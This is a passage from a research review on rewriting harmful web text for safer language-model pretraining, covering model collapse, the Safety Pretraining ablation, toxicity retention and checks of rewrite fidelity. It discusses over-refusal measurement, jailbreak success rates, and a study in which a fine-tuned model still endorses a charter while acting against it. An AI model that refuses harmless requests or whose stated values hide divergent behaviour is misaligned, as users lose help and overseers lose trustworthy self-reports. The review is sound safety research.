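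| Synthetic text | Used alone, compared with web text | Best share in a mixture with web text |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages rephrased in clear prose | No faster | About 30% |
| Web pages rephrased as questions and answers | No faster | About 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% |
| New textbooks | Clearly worse | Often under 5% in small runs, higher in large ones |

With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The estimate of 30% as the best share of rephrased text is approximate, because the detailed search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. The comparison with unfiltered web pages also makes rephrasing look better than it would against filtered ones, because rephrasing cleans up bad pages as well as rewording them.

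Kang and colleagues also estimated the loss each mixture would reach with unlimited data and model size. The estimate was lower for the one-third mixture than for web text alone. This seems to contradict the regression result, but its proof assumes that the real training data and the test data come from the same distribution. Kang and colleagues trained on raw web pages and tested on other collections, including Wikipedia articles, so clean prose could help even if it misrepresented the pages it came from. A safety rewriter is supposed to preserve the meaning of its sources, so its errors matter more than this test suggests.

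### A fixed rewriter

A model that repeatedly rewrites its own output may keep producing new sentences. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models paraphrase the opening sentences of 450 books, film scripts and news stories for 50 rounds. In each round, the model received only the previous version.

The results depended mainly on the decoding method. When the model always output the most likely next token, sentences soon fell into short cycles. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When token selection included some randomness, the variety lasted much longer. GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 distinct versions per sentence in 50 rounds, depending on the collection, and 104 to 163 in 500. In the last 50 of the 500 rounds, at least 66% of the sentences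 in each collection were still taking new forms.

These counts treat any change in wording as a new version, so they don't measure whether the meaning survived. The data-processing inequality applies to every round, so if one pass removes an opinion, no later pass can recover it from the text. Repeated rewriting can therefore keep producing new wordings of a post while losing its author's position. Geng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which repeated generation distorted information despite prompts to preserve the meaning.

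Small losses compound over repeated rewrites. If each pass kept 95% of the remaining details, ten passes would leave about 60% of the original ones. A developer who wants a tenth version of a document would lose only 5% by rewriting the stored source instead of the ninth version.

### How successive models lose variance

The basic mechanism of model collapse appears even when a bell curve takes the place of the language model. Start with a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Draw n samples, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n samples from that one, and repeat. If x̄ is the mean of the samples, the fitted variance is

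s² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean:

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right has an expected value of nσ² and the second an expected value of σ², so

E[s²] = (nσ² − σ²) / n = (1 − 1/n)σ²

The expected variance shrinks by the same factor every round. With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With n = 10,000, 99% remains after the same number of rounds, so larger samples greatly slow the loss.

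The expected variance understates how much a typical run narrows, because a few runs that stay wide pull up the average. The logarithm of the variance falls by slightly more than 2/n per round on average, so a typical run with n = 100 keeps about 13% of its original variance after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by single runs, since developers can't afford to repeat a whole series of training runs and average the results.

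Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But individual runs still narrow, as *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance in repeated Gaussian fitting tends to zero with probability 1. The mean also drifts. With the corrected variance, its expected squared distance from the starting point after t rounds is tσ²/n. After 100 rounds of 100 samples each, this equals σ², so the mean typically ends up about one original standard deviation from where it began. For a corpus, this would correspond to a slow change in average tone or opinion alongside a loss of variety.

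### Why rare content disappears first

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which it mixes up different kinds of content and its output no longer resembles the original data. Rare content disappears first because random sampling is more likely to miss it. If each round fills a large new corpus by drawing items at random from the old one, with replacement, an item with an expected count of k has a probability of about e⁻ᵏ of not appearing at all, and no later round can bring it back.

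| Copies at the start | Chance of loss after 1 round | Chance of loss after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 18% |
| 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

A real language model generalizes, so it may produce a rare sentence that its training data lacked. But it can't generalize its way to a missing fact, such as the name of a particular victim or the date of a local vote. Ott (2025) notes in *Context Collapse* that average performance can look stable while rare patterns are already fading, so average test scores may not reveal the loss.

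Complete collapse, where only one item is left, takes far longer. Schaeffer and colleagues show that in a model of this kind, the expected number of rounds until this happens is proportional to the size of the corpus times its entropy, a measure of how varied it is. Taken literally, this means developers could train trillions of models on web-sized corpora before noticing the onset of complete collapse. But the table shows that the rarest items can disappear within a few rounds, whatever the size of the corpus.

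### Keeping the original data

The early experiments on collapse usually discarded each dataset after use and trained the next model entirely on new synthetic data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the original data and adding each new synthetic dataset to it. They proved that the difference is decisive in linear regression. With T examples per round, d inputs and noise of variance σ², the test error after n rounds of replacement is

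σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

If the data accumulate, it is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ σ²d / (T − d − 1) × π²/6

The dataset from round i makes up only 1/i of the training data in that round, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The size of the dataset alone doesn't explain the benefit, since if the dataset grows but contains no original data, the error still rises without limit, though more slowly. The table gives the error relative to the first model.

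| Round | New data replace the old | Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | All data kept, including the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Replacing the data raised the test loss in every configuration, and by the eighth round a 125-million-parameter model was producing non-words such as "possibilitant". When the data accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell. In models that generate pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer appeared. Keeping the original data can therefore protect average quality without fully protecting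 rare details.

Other theoretical work also finds that real data prevent collapse. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites an older statistical result that estimates from synthetic data have twice the variance of estimates from the real data used to generate it. This agrees with the formula above for the second round of replacement. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that a simple statistical language model always collapses when trained on synthetic data alone. Even when the mixture includes real data, the developer has to limit the synthetic part to keep the model close to the original distribution.

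A model trained without real data can also avoid collapse if the model that supplies its training data has real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on each other's output. In one example, a model trains only on synthetic data and doesn't collapse, because the model that produces the data learns only from stable sources. Whether a model collapses depends on whether errors from an unstable source can reach it through the network.

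### Disagreement over what counts as collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, an error that grows without limit, the loss of rare data and the appearance of invented data. Two groups looked at the same graph of an image generator's error, which doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

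The same distinction explains much of why the two theoretical results differ. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether synthetic data leave a permanent error, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing, and a model can have a permanent error that never grows.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, especially that developers discard their real data after each round. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit, but they do expect models to lose some rare content, though they don't know how much or how fast. Rylan Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on accumulating data, so this review isn't entirely independent. The criticism still holds for web data in general, but not for safety rewriting, because flagged originals stay out of the training data.

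### Changing only some tokens

A developer can also limit the damage by changing less of each document. Zhu and colleagues propose token-level editing, in which a language model reads a human-written text and calculates the probability of each token xᵢ given the tokens before it. The rule is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ if P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) < p

x′ᵢ = a new token drawn from the model's predictions otherwise

Zhu and colleagues set the threshold p at 0.99, so the model can replace only tokens to which it assigned a probability of at least 0.99. In a biomedical dataset, 27% of tokens had a probability of at least 0.9, and fewer would pass the stricter threshold. When the model resamples a token with a probability of 0.99, it will also usually draw the same token again, so most of the text stays unchanged.

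In the regression setting, Zhu and colleagues prove that the error under repeated editing never exceeds

2σ²d / (T − d − 1)

or twice the error of the first model. The original data contribute their noise once, and each edit adds new noise to one data point. If no point changes more than once, the edits can't add more noise than the originals had, which gives the factor of 2. The proof makes exactly that assumption, but a real system might edit the same token in every round. Schaeffer and colleagues criticized a 2024 version of the proof for assuming that the number of edits falls by a fixed proportion each round, when in an experiment with GPT-2 it fell only slightly.

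When Zhu and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on edited text, its average score rose only slightly, from 32.75 to 33.11. Their editing rule is also unsuitable for detoxification because it changes the most predictable words and leaves surprising ones alone, which would include many slurs. A safety rewriter would need to choose tokens differently, but keeping most of the author's words is still a reason to delete an insult rather than turn the whole post into a lesson.

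### Using several models

Variety among models can also slow collapse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After each round of training, they pooled the output, shuffled it and divided it among the models again.

A single model did best at first because it trained on all the data, while grouped models each trained on a share. But over ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average perplexity. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with original text in each round also helped, but it didn't remove the advantage of using several models. The single-model system deteriorated more sharply when the model was larger. The models in a group were copies that differed only in their training data, so rewriting models from different companies might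 preserve more variety, or less if they tend to rewrite text in the same ways.

### When rewriting is concentrated in one subject

None of these experiments rewrote only the harmful part of a corpus, so their implications for safety rewriting can only be inferred. In a corpus of a million documents, a rewriter could replace 5% of the total but 90% of the documents on one sensitive subject, such as racist violence.

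| | Documents | Rewritten | Original | Rewritten share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive subject | 40,000 | 36,000 | 4,000 | 90% |
| Everything else | 960,000 | 14,000 | 946,000 | 1.5% |
| Whole corpus | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 950,000 | 5% |

The overall share of 5% isn't directly comparable to the 30% that worked well for Kang and colleagues. They mixed rewrites with ordinary web text throughout the corpus, whereas here a student learns about racist violence almost entirely from rewrites. If the regression formula applied to each subject separately, the floor from consistent errors would be 0.81|δ|² for the sensitive subject, 324 times the 0.0025|δ|² it gives for the corpus as a whole. Language models carry knowledge from one subject to another, so the real difference should be smaller.

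The 4,000 remaining originals may also help less than 4,000 randomly chosen ones would. Hodel and West added a random sample of original text, but these documents are still in the corpus because a classifier found them harmless, so they probably contain few of the angry, explicit or unusual accounts that the rewriter changed.

The risk grows if the developer trains a new rewriter on this corpus and has it rewrite the 36,000 rewrites. Other subjects would still have plenty of human text, but conditions for the sensitive one would be close to those in the replacement experiments. Keeping the first set of rewrites in the training data should slow the drift, but it would also keep the corpus close to the first rewriter's version of the subject, including any errors. It would be safer to store the originals outside the training data and have each new rewriter start from them. The new rewriter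 could still reproduce patterns learned from earlier rewrites, but it would be working from the original facts and opinions.

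## How models trained on rewritten data behave

*Safety Pretraining* provides the most direct evidence of how safety rewriting affects a trained model. Adding recontextualized web pages to the training data made a small model less likely to comply with harmful requests, and adding refusals and moral lessons reduced compliance further. Other research suggests that a model also needs some raw toxic text to recognize toxicity, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether rewritten text can replace it.

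### The Safety Pretraining experiment

Maini and colleagues trained a series of models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same pretraining data. Each model then went through nearly the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. All the models then refused almost every harmful request, so their refusal rates were too similar to compare. Fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety often weakens a model's refusals, so the researchers fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured how much its refusals weakened.

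| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after the mathematics training | Average on nine benchmarks | TriviaQA (factual recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| The same, plus recontextualized pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | – | – |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

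Training only on the safest pages made the model less safe than training on the raw data, which included harmful pages. Maini and colleagues say this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding recontextualized versions of the mildly harmful pages brought the rate of unsafe responses 5.2 points below the rate with raw data. Adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5 points and adding moral education by a further 5.1, although the paper describes moral education as the largest gain.

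Tagging harmful text during pretraining and steering the model away from the tag reduced the rate to about 8%. At each step, the steering software discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The tagged text stays in the training data, so this result does not show the effect of rewriting alone. When the researchers introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining, the rate was about 30%.

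### What the ablation can't separate

An ablation adds or removes one component at a time to measure what each contributes, but each component here combines several changes. The recontextualized pages added billions of tokens, subjects that the safest pages rarely cover, and genres such as podcasts and classroom scripts, any of which might have helped. A fairer control would replace these pages with the same amount of harmless text, rewritten in the same 12 formats. Training a model on that mixture would show how much of the gain comes from the harmful subjects.

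The refusals show an assistant declining a harmful request, which is what the test measures, so they would probably help even if a model had invented them without reading any web page. The experiment also added the types of data in only one order, so moral education might have helped more if it had come before the refusals, or very little without them.

Some of the same researchers ran a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten and refusal data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Under ordinary decoding, the models that got these data after 20% or 60% were the safest before instruction tuning, and the one trained only on safe pages was again the least safe. This makes it less likely that extra tokens were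 all that mattered, because then the model that had the new data from the start should have done best. The researchers introduced the rewrites and refusals together, so this experiment doesn't separate their effects either.

An outside test in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) was less encouraging. It compared a baseline model and a filtered model from *Safety Pretraining*, both with various added defences. On average, the filtered versions resisted fine-tuning on harmful answers only slightly better than the baseline versions, and they were especially vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of harmful compliance. This doesn't contradict the ablation, because deliberate attacks are a harder test than mathematics lessons, but it suggests that developers should expect less protection against such attacks.

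### Whether the model keeps the knowledge

The benchmark scores give little evidence that recontextualization preserved the pages' facts. On TriviaQA, the model trained only on the safest pages scored 34.6%, and adding the recontextualized pages lowered the score to 33.0%. Rewrites that drop names and dates, as the Duluth rewrite did, could explain the drop, but it is small enough that it could have other causes.

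Sam and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark. Their model scored 12.7% with the safety data present from the start and 6.0% with safe pages alone. These much lower scores suggest that they ran the test differently, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Most trivia questions can also be answered from many harmless pages, so a better test would ask about facts that appear only in the flagged documents, as Jiang and colleagues did with their fictional companies.

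### Over-refusal

A model pretrained on many refusals might also refuse harmless requests. *Safety Pretraining* reports "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in its introduction, but states in its results section that there seems to be no such effect.

One test used 300 prompts from PHTest, a collection of requests that sound harmful or touch on controversial subjects but are harmless. GPT-4o-mini classified each answer as helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. The models trained on the safety data were about as helpful as the baseline, or more so.

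With 300 prompts, the test could detect a large increase in refusals but not a small one. If two models each refuse a share p of the prompts, and chance affects each result independently, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / 300)

For p = 20%, the margin is 6.4 percentage points. Giving both models the same prompts should narrow it somewhat, but a real increase of two or three points could still go unnoticed. An increase of that size would matter to a company that answers millions of questions a day.

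The scoring also counts an evasive answer as compliance. A model trained on gentle lessons for schoolchildren may well answer a question about poisons with general remarks about safety, and a developer would notice this only by checking the share of unhelpful answers.

The follow-up study tested everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. Under standard decoding, models trained on the safety data from early on complied slightly more often. When steered away from the harmfulness tag, they refused slightly more often, but more of the answers they gave were helpful. These results may explain the two statements in *Safety Pretraining*, if the modest drawback comes from the steering and not from the data.

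### The case for keeping some toxic text

The finding that the safest data produced the least safe model fits earlier work on filtering. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text after removing documents above various toxicity scores, then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic statements. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognizing toxicity. The model that recognized toxicity best on every test set was pretrained on data with the *least* toxic documents removed.

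Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that this matters for safety as well as for content moderation. A model that represents toxicity clearly should be easier to steer away from it. Their explanation starts from the fact that a language model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features must share directions. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

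Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

A value of 0 means the feature has a direction to itself. With N features in M dimensions, where N is greater than M, the most entangled feature must have a value of at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). For 12 features in 4 dimensions, that is 0.43. Some overlap is unavoidable, but some features can overlap more than others. In a toy model of this size, a rare feature became steadily less entangled as Li and colleagues added more examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap with those of harmless concepts, in which case suppressing it will damage them too.

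To test the idea on language models, the researchers trained Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan's /pol/ board, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The models became better at identifying toxic statements as the share of 4chan posts rose. The researchers also trained linear classifiers to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using the output of each attention head, a small component of the model. With 25% 4chan data, average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than with none, but more heads reached high accuracy, and steering uses those heads.

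Li and colleagues then applied several detoxification methods to the models. Steering pushes the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity, and preference training (DPO) teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The table compares the model trained on clean data with the model trained on 10% 4chan data, which gave the best results with steering. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

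| Method | Toxicity on ToxiGen, clean → 10% toxic | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, clean → 10% toxic | Loss, clean → 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 | 2.60 → 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 | 2.62 → 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 → 37.6 | 28.0 → 25.8 | 2.68 → 2.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 | 2.71 → 2.73 |
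| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 | 2.63 → 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 → 8.2 | 20.4 → 14.3 | 2.72 → 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 | 2.88 → 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without detoxification, but less toxic after both were detoxified with any of the methods. Preference training provides the best evidence, because toxicity fell sharply on both tests at almost the same loss.

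The steering results are weaker than they look, because the same setting did more damage to the model trained on 4chan than to the clean one. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with adversarial prompts, which succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. With 200 prompts, that gap could be due to chance.

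### Knowledge and behaviour respond differently to filtering

Deleting text works better when the aim is to keep a model from learning specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. They suggest that a model needs some exposure to harmful text to resist general tendencies, such as writing insults or agreeing to harmful requests, but doesn't need it to remain ignorant of precise technical knowledge.

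In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found further support for this distinction, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical tokens from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Linear classifiers could still pick out medical text from the models' activations almost as well as with unfiltered models. After refusal training, the largest filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same training, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. When they removed whole documents instead of tokens, the model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

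Rathi and Radford think the filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder to detect, because most of the words in a hateful sentence also appear in harmless ones. A model can't recognize "people like you should go home" as hostile just from how rarely its words appeared in training.

Whether a developer should rewrite or delete harmful text depends on what makes it harmful. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous because of the facts they contain, so deleting them is safer than rewriting them in a way that preserves those facts. Rewriting makes more sense for abuse, where most of the harm comes from the tone, but abuse is also the kind of text that a model may benefit from seeing in its original form.

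### Could rewritten text do the same job?

Recontextualized text might teach a model about toxicity without the toxic wording. It covers the same subjects as the original and, unlike raw 4chan posts, explains what is wrong with them. In the *Safety Pretraining* ablation, training on recontextualized pages gave a lower attack success rate than training on the raw originals, so by that measure they were at least an adequate substitute.

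Recognizing toxicity is a different skill, however. SafeWeb excludes even an insult quoted for criticism, because it judges safety sentence by sentence. The resulting text contains many descriptions of hostility but few examples, so a model trained on it may learn that racist abuse is wrong without learning to recognize it in an unfamiliar form. Detoxifying paraphrase provides even less to learn from, since it leaves no sign of the original insult.

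Sam and colleagues provide the nearest evidence. They trained linear classifiers to separate safe from unsafe web pages using the models' final-layer activations. Introducing the rewritten and refusal data earlier made the two kinds of page slightly easier to separate without tags, and the improvement was larger with them. But the comparison didn't include a model trained on the untagged originals, so it doesn't show whether training on rewritten text makes the pages as easy to separate as training on the raw text would.

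A direct test would be fairly inexpensive to run. Li and colleagues used posts from the same 4chan board that Jiang and colleagues had a model detoxify. Researchers could train separate copies of Olmo-1B on clean text plus either raw, paraphrased, or recontextualized posts from that board, or the same number of harmless forum posts, then compare how well each model identifies toxicity and how easily preference training removes its toxic output. Comparison with the model trained on harmless posts would also show whether the 4chan data helped in the original experiment because it was toxic or because it added informal conversation to a corpus of web pages.

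### Whether values taught through documents last

Moral education rests on the idea that training a model on text about a principle changes how it behaves later. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, published in September 2026, tested this idea on models with up to 110 billion parameters. Its documents come from a specification rather than web pages, so they teach values much more directly than most rewrites would.

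In the main experiment, a model assigns crews to trading runs in a fictional world. It can follow a charter of rules about qualifications and fair turns, or it can choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. On new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples (2%) instead showed the cheapest crew being chosen against the charter, that rate dropped to 13%. In conversation, this model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values wouldn't have revealed the change.

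The charter documents also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules in 53% of cases, up from 19% without the documents, while Gemma 3 27B's rate rose only from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed models following the two rules with documents that only described this behaviour. If rewritten data work the same way, refusal dialogues, which demonstrate the behaviour, may have a more lasting effect than articles about ethical principles. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, in a much simpler setting than real use.

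The effect of the charter documents also depends on the type of later training. With Gemma 4 26B, they made a clear difference after supervised fine-tuning but very little after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. According to the same paper, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found that the effects of such documents tend to disappear when developers train a model to reason.

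Training on rewritten data works best when later training does not push the model toward particular values. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. The mathematics training in *Safety Pretraining* was also an easy case, because school arithmetic contains nothing for or against helping with a crime. A harder test would mix examples of harmful compliance into the mathematics problems and measure how many it takes to cancel the benefit of the rewritten data.

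## Checking a rewrite against its source

A developer can look for errors such as dropped dates or reversed opinions by comparing rewrites with their sources before spending money on training a student model. The simplest comparisons detect little more than a change of subject. Others can find a reversed claim or a missing detail, but they take more computation, and the developer must decide which changes to allow.

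### Comparing a single pair

Embedding similarity is the cheapest check. If a and b are the embeddings of the source and the rewrite, it is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the embeddings of the source and the rewrite point in the same direction. The check usually catches an apology in place of a rewrite, or a rewrite on the wrong subject. It is much worse at catching a small change that reverses a claim, such as when a rewriter turns "That idiot Marsh voted against the tram line in March, and I'm done with her" into "Marsh voted for the tram line in March, and I no longer support her."

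| Check | Likely result for this pair |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | High, because the subject and most of the content match |
| Entailment | Contradiction in both directions |
| Question answering | "How did Marsh vote?" gets "against" from the source and "for" from the rewrite |
| Claim-by-claim comparison | The month and the loss of support survive, but the vote is reversed |
| Model judge | A capable judge should report the reversed vote |

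One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Classifiers can estimate this, and a developer needs to run them in both directions. If the source doesn't entail the rewrite, the rewriter has added or changed something, and if the rewrite doesn't entail the source, the rewriter has left something out. A version of the post that only omitted "in March" would pass the first check and fail the second.

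Safety rewriting makes both tests harder to apply because some changes in meaning are intended. A good detoxifying paraphrase doesn't entail that Marsh is an idiot, and a recontextualized page contains explanations that its source doesn't entail. A single verdict on the whole text can't separate these changes from mistakes.

Question answering gives more specific results. A model writes questions about the source and answers them twice, once from the source and once from the rewrite, and software compares the answers. Questions written from the rewrite and answered from the source reveal additions. The method can only find differences that the questions cover, and the answering model must rely on the text alone. A model trained on text about the Duluth lynchings might answer "1920" from memory, even though the rewrite gives the date only as "a long time ago".

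Claim-by-claim comparison is more thorough. A model splits each text into separate claims and looks for support for each one in the other text. This gives two scores:

kept = source claims that the rewrite supports / all source claims

added = rewrite claims that the source doesn't support / all rewrite claims

The developer can exclude insults from the first score and required explanations from the second. The scores still depend on how the developer counts claims that become vaguer. The opening of the rewrite kept two of the Duluth page's eight facts intact, made three vaguer and dropped three. The share of facts kept is therefore 25% if the vaguer facts count as lost and 63% if they count as kept.

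A model judge can compare the two texts on tone and implication as well as facts, but its verdicts need checking too. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) collected 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets and wrote down what was wrong with each. Thirty-six were attempts at detoxification, with faults such as changed meanings, omissions, refusals, added comments and replies to the sentence instead of rewrites. When other models diagnosed the same outputs, GPT-4o named the same fault as the human in 66.3% of cases, Qwen-2.5-32B in 68.7% and Qwen-2.5-1.5B in 30.7%. A judge small enough to run over a whole corpus may therefore miss many faults.

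These figures don't show how often a judge would notice a bad rewrite. The prompt told the models to find a fault, and they could consult a reference answer, which a developer checking a new corpus wouldn't have. But a judge that named the wrong fault might still have rejected the output. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

### The fidelity check in Kimi K2's pipeline

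At least one large developer includes a fidelity check in its rewriting pipeline. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI rephrased knowledge-rich text for a trillion-parameter model. The aim was to improve quality, not safety, by helping the model learn more from each good document without training on the same wording repeatedly.

The pipeline splits a long document into segments, rewrites them in order in a range of styles and perspectives while preserving the context, and joins the results. Working in segments prevents the rewriter's output length limit from shortening long documents. Finally, the pipeline checks each rewritten passage for "semantic alignment" with its source, which the team call an initial quality control step.

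The team don't say in this description how they measure alignment, what score a passage needs or how many passages fail, so other developers can't tell how strict the check is. "Semantic alignment" could mean embedding similarity, which would probably accept the reversed tram vote, or a claim-by-claim comparison, which should reject it. The team list factual accuracy, hallucination and unintended toxicity among the unsolved problems of using such data at larger scale.

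### AraDetox: high similarity, imperfect fidelity

The gap between similarity and fidelity is clearest in *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026), a dataset of Arabic social-media posts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each detoxified 10,500 harmful posts, writing one version in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal written language, and one each in Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian Arabic, for a total of 84,000 rewrites. The prompts instructed the models to keep each post's meaning, target, stance, sentiment and intent.

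El-Haj measured similarity with E5, a multilingual embedding model. Three native speakers then rated all eight versions of 300 posts without knowing that language models had written them. They judged whether each version preserved the meaning and whether it added anything. El-Haj also ran three sentiment classifiers on the full dataset. The last column of the table shows the average of the classifiers' results, which is 74% for the original posts.

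| Rewriter and variety | Mean similarity | Meaning preserved | New content | Classified as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MSA | 0.924 | 86.3% | 13.1% | 52% |
| GPT-5, Gulf | 0.930 | 91.6% | 24.8% | 70% |
| GPT-5, Levantine | 0.930 | 91.8% | 24.3% | 71% |
| GPT-5, Egyptian | 0.927 | 91.7% | 24.2% | 69% |
| Gemini, MSA | 0.919 | 92.6% | 12.4% | 56% |
| Gemini, Gulf | 0.924 | 91.5% | 15.5% | 68% |
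| Gemini, Levantine | 0.928 | 91.7% | 13.8% | 70% |
| Gemini, Egyptian | 0.925 | 89.4% | 17.5% | 68% |

Every rewrite passed El-Haj's similarity threshold of 0.70, including the 7% to 14% that raters found hadn't preserved the meaning, so the threshold was useless as a filter. E5 similarity scores typically fall between about 0.7 and 1, according to the models' documentation, so even a mean of 0.92 is weaker evidence of preserved meaning than it looks. A better baseline would be the average similarity between each post and a rewrite of a different post.

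Raising the threshold to 0.90 would have removed roughly 20% to 29% of the rewrites. That would be worthwhile only if the low-scoring rewrites were the ones that had changed the meaning, and the averages give little reason to expect this. GPT-5's MSA versions and Gemini's Gulf versions had the same mean similarity, but the raters accepted the meaning of 86.3% of GPT-5's versions and 91.5% of Gemini's. El-Haj has released the ratings, so other researchers could test whether similarity scores match the raters' judgments of individual rewrites.

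The share of rewrites with preserved meaning also overstates fidelity, because raters often accepted additions. For GPT-5's Levantine versions, 91.8% of ratings were positive for meaning, and raters reported new content in 24.3%, so the two overlapped in at least 16% of ratings. At most 76% can have been positive for meaning with no new content reported. El-Haj concludes that the additions mostly supplement the original message. That may be acceptable in a moderated conversation, but a student model would learn the additions as if people had written them.

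Sentiment changed too, especially in MSA, where GPT-5's rewrites reduced the share of negative posts by about 22 percentage points. The criticism in those posts may have survived, because a sentiment classifier may simply respond to insults. Gemini's MSA versions lost almost as much negativity, yet the raters gave them the best score for meaning. But a yes-or-no question about meaning may not show that a complaint has become milder. In one of El-Haj's examples, "No, you are the dog, you pig" becomes a statement that the other person is behaving unacceptably. El-Haj considers the criticism preserved, although the original contains no claim about behaviour.

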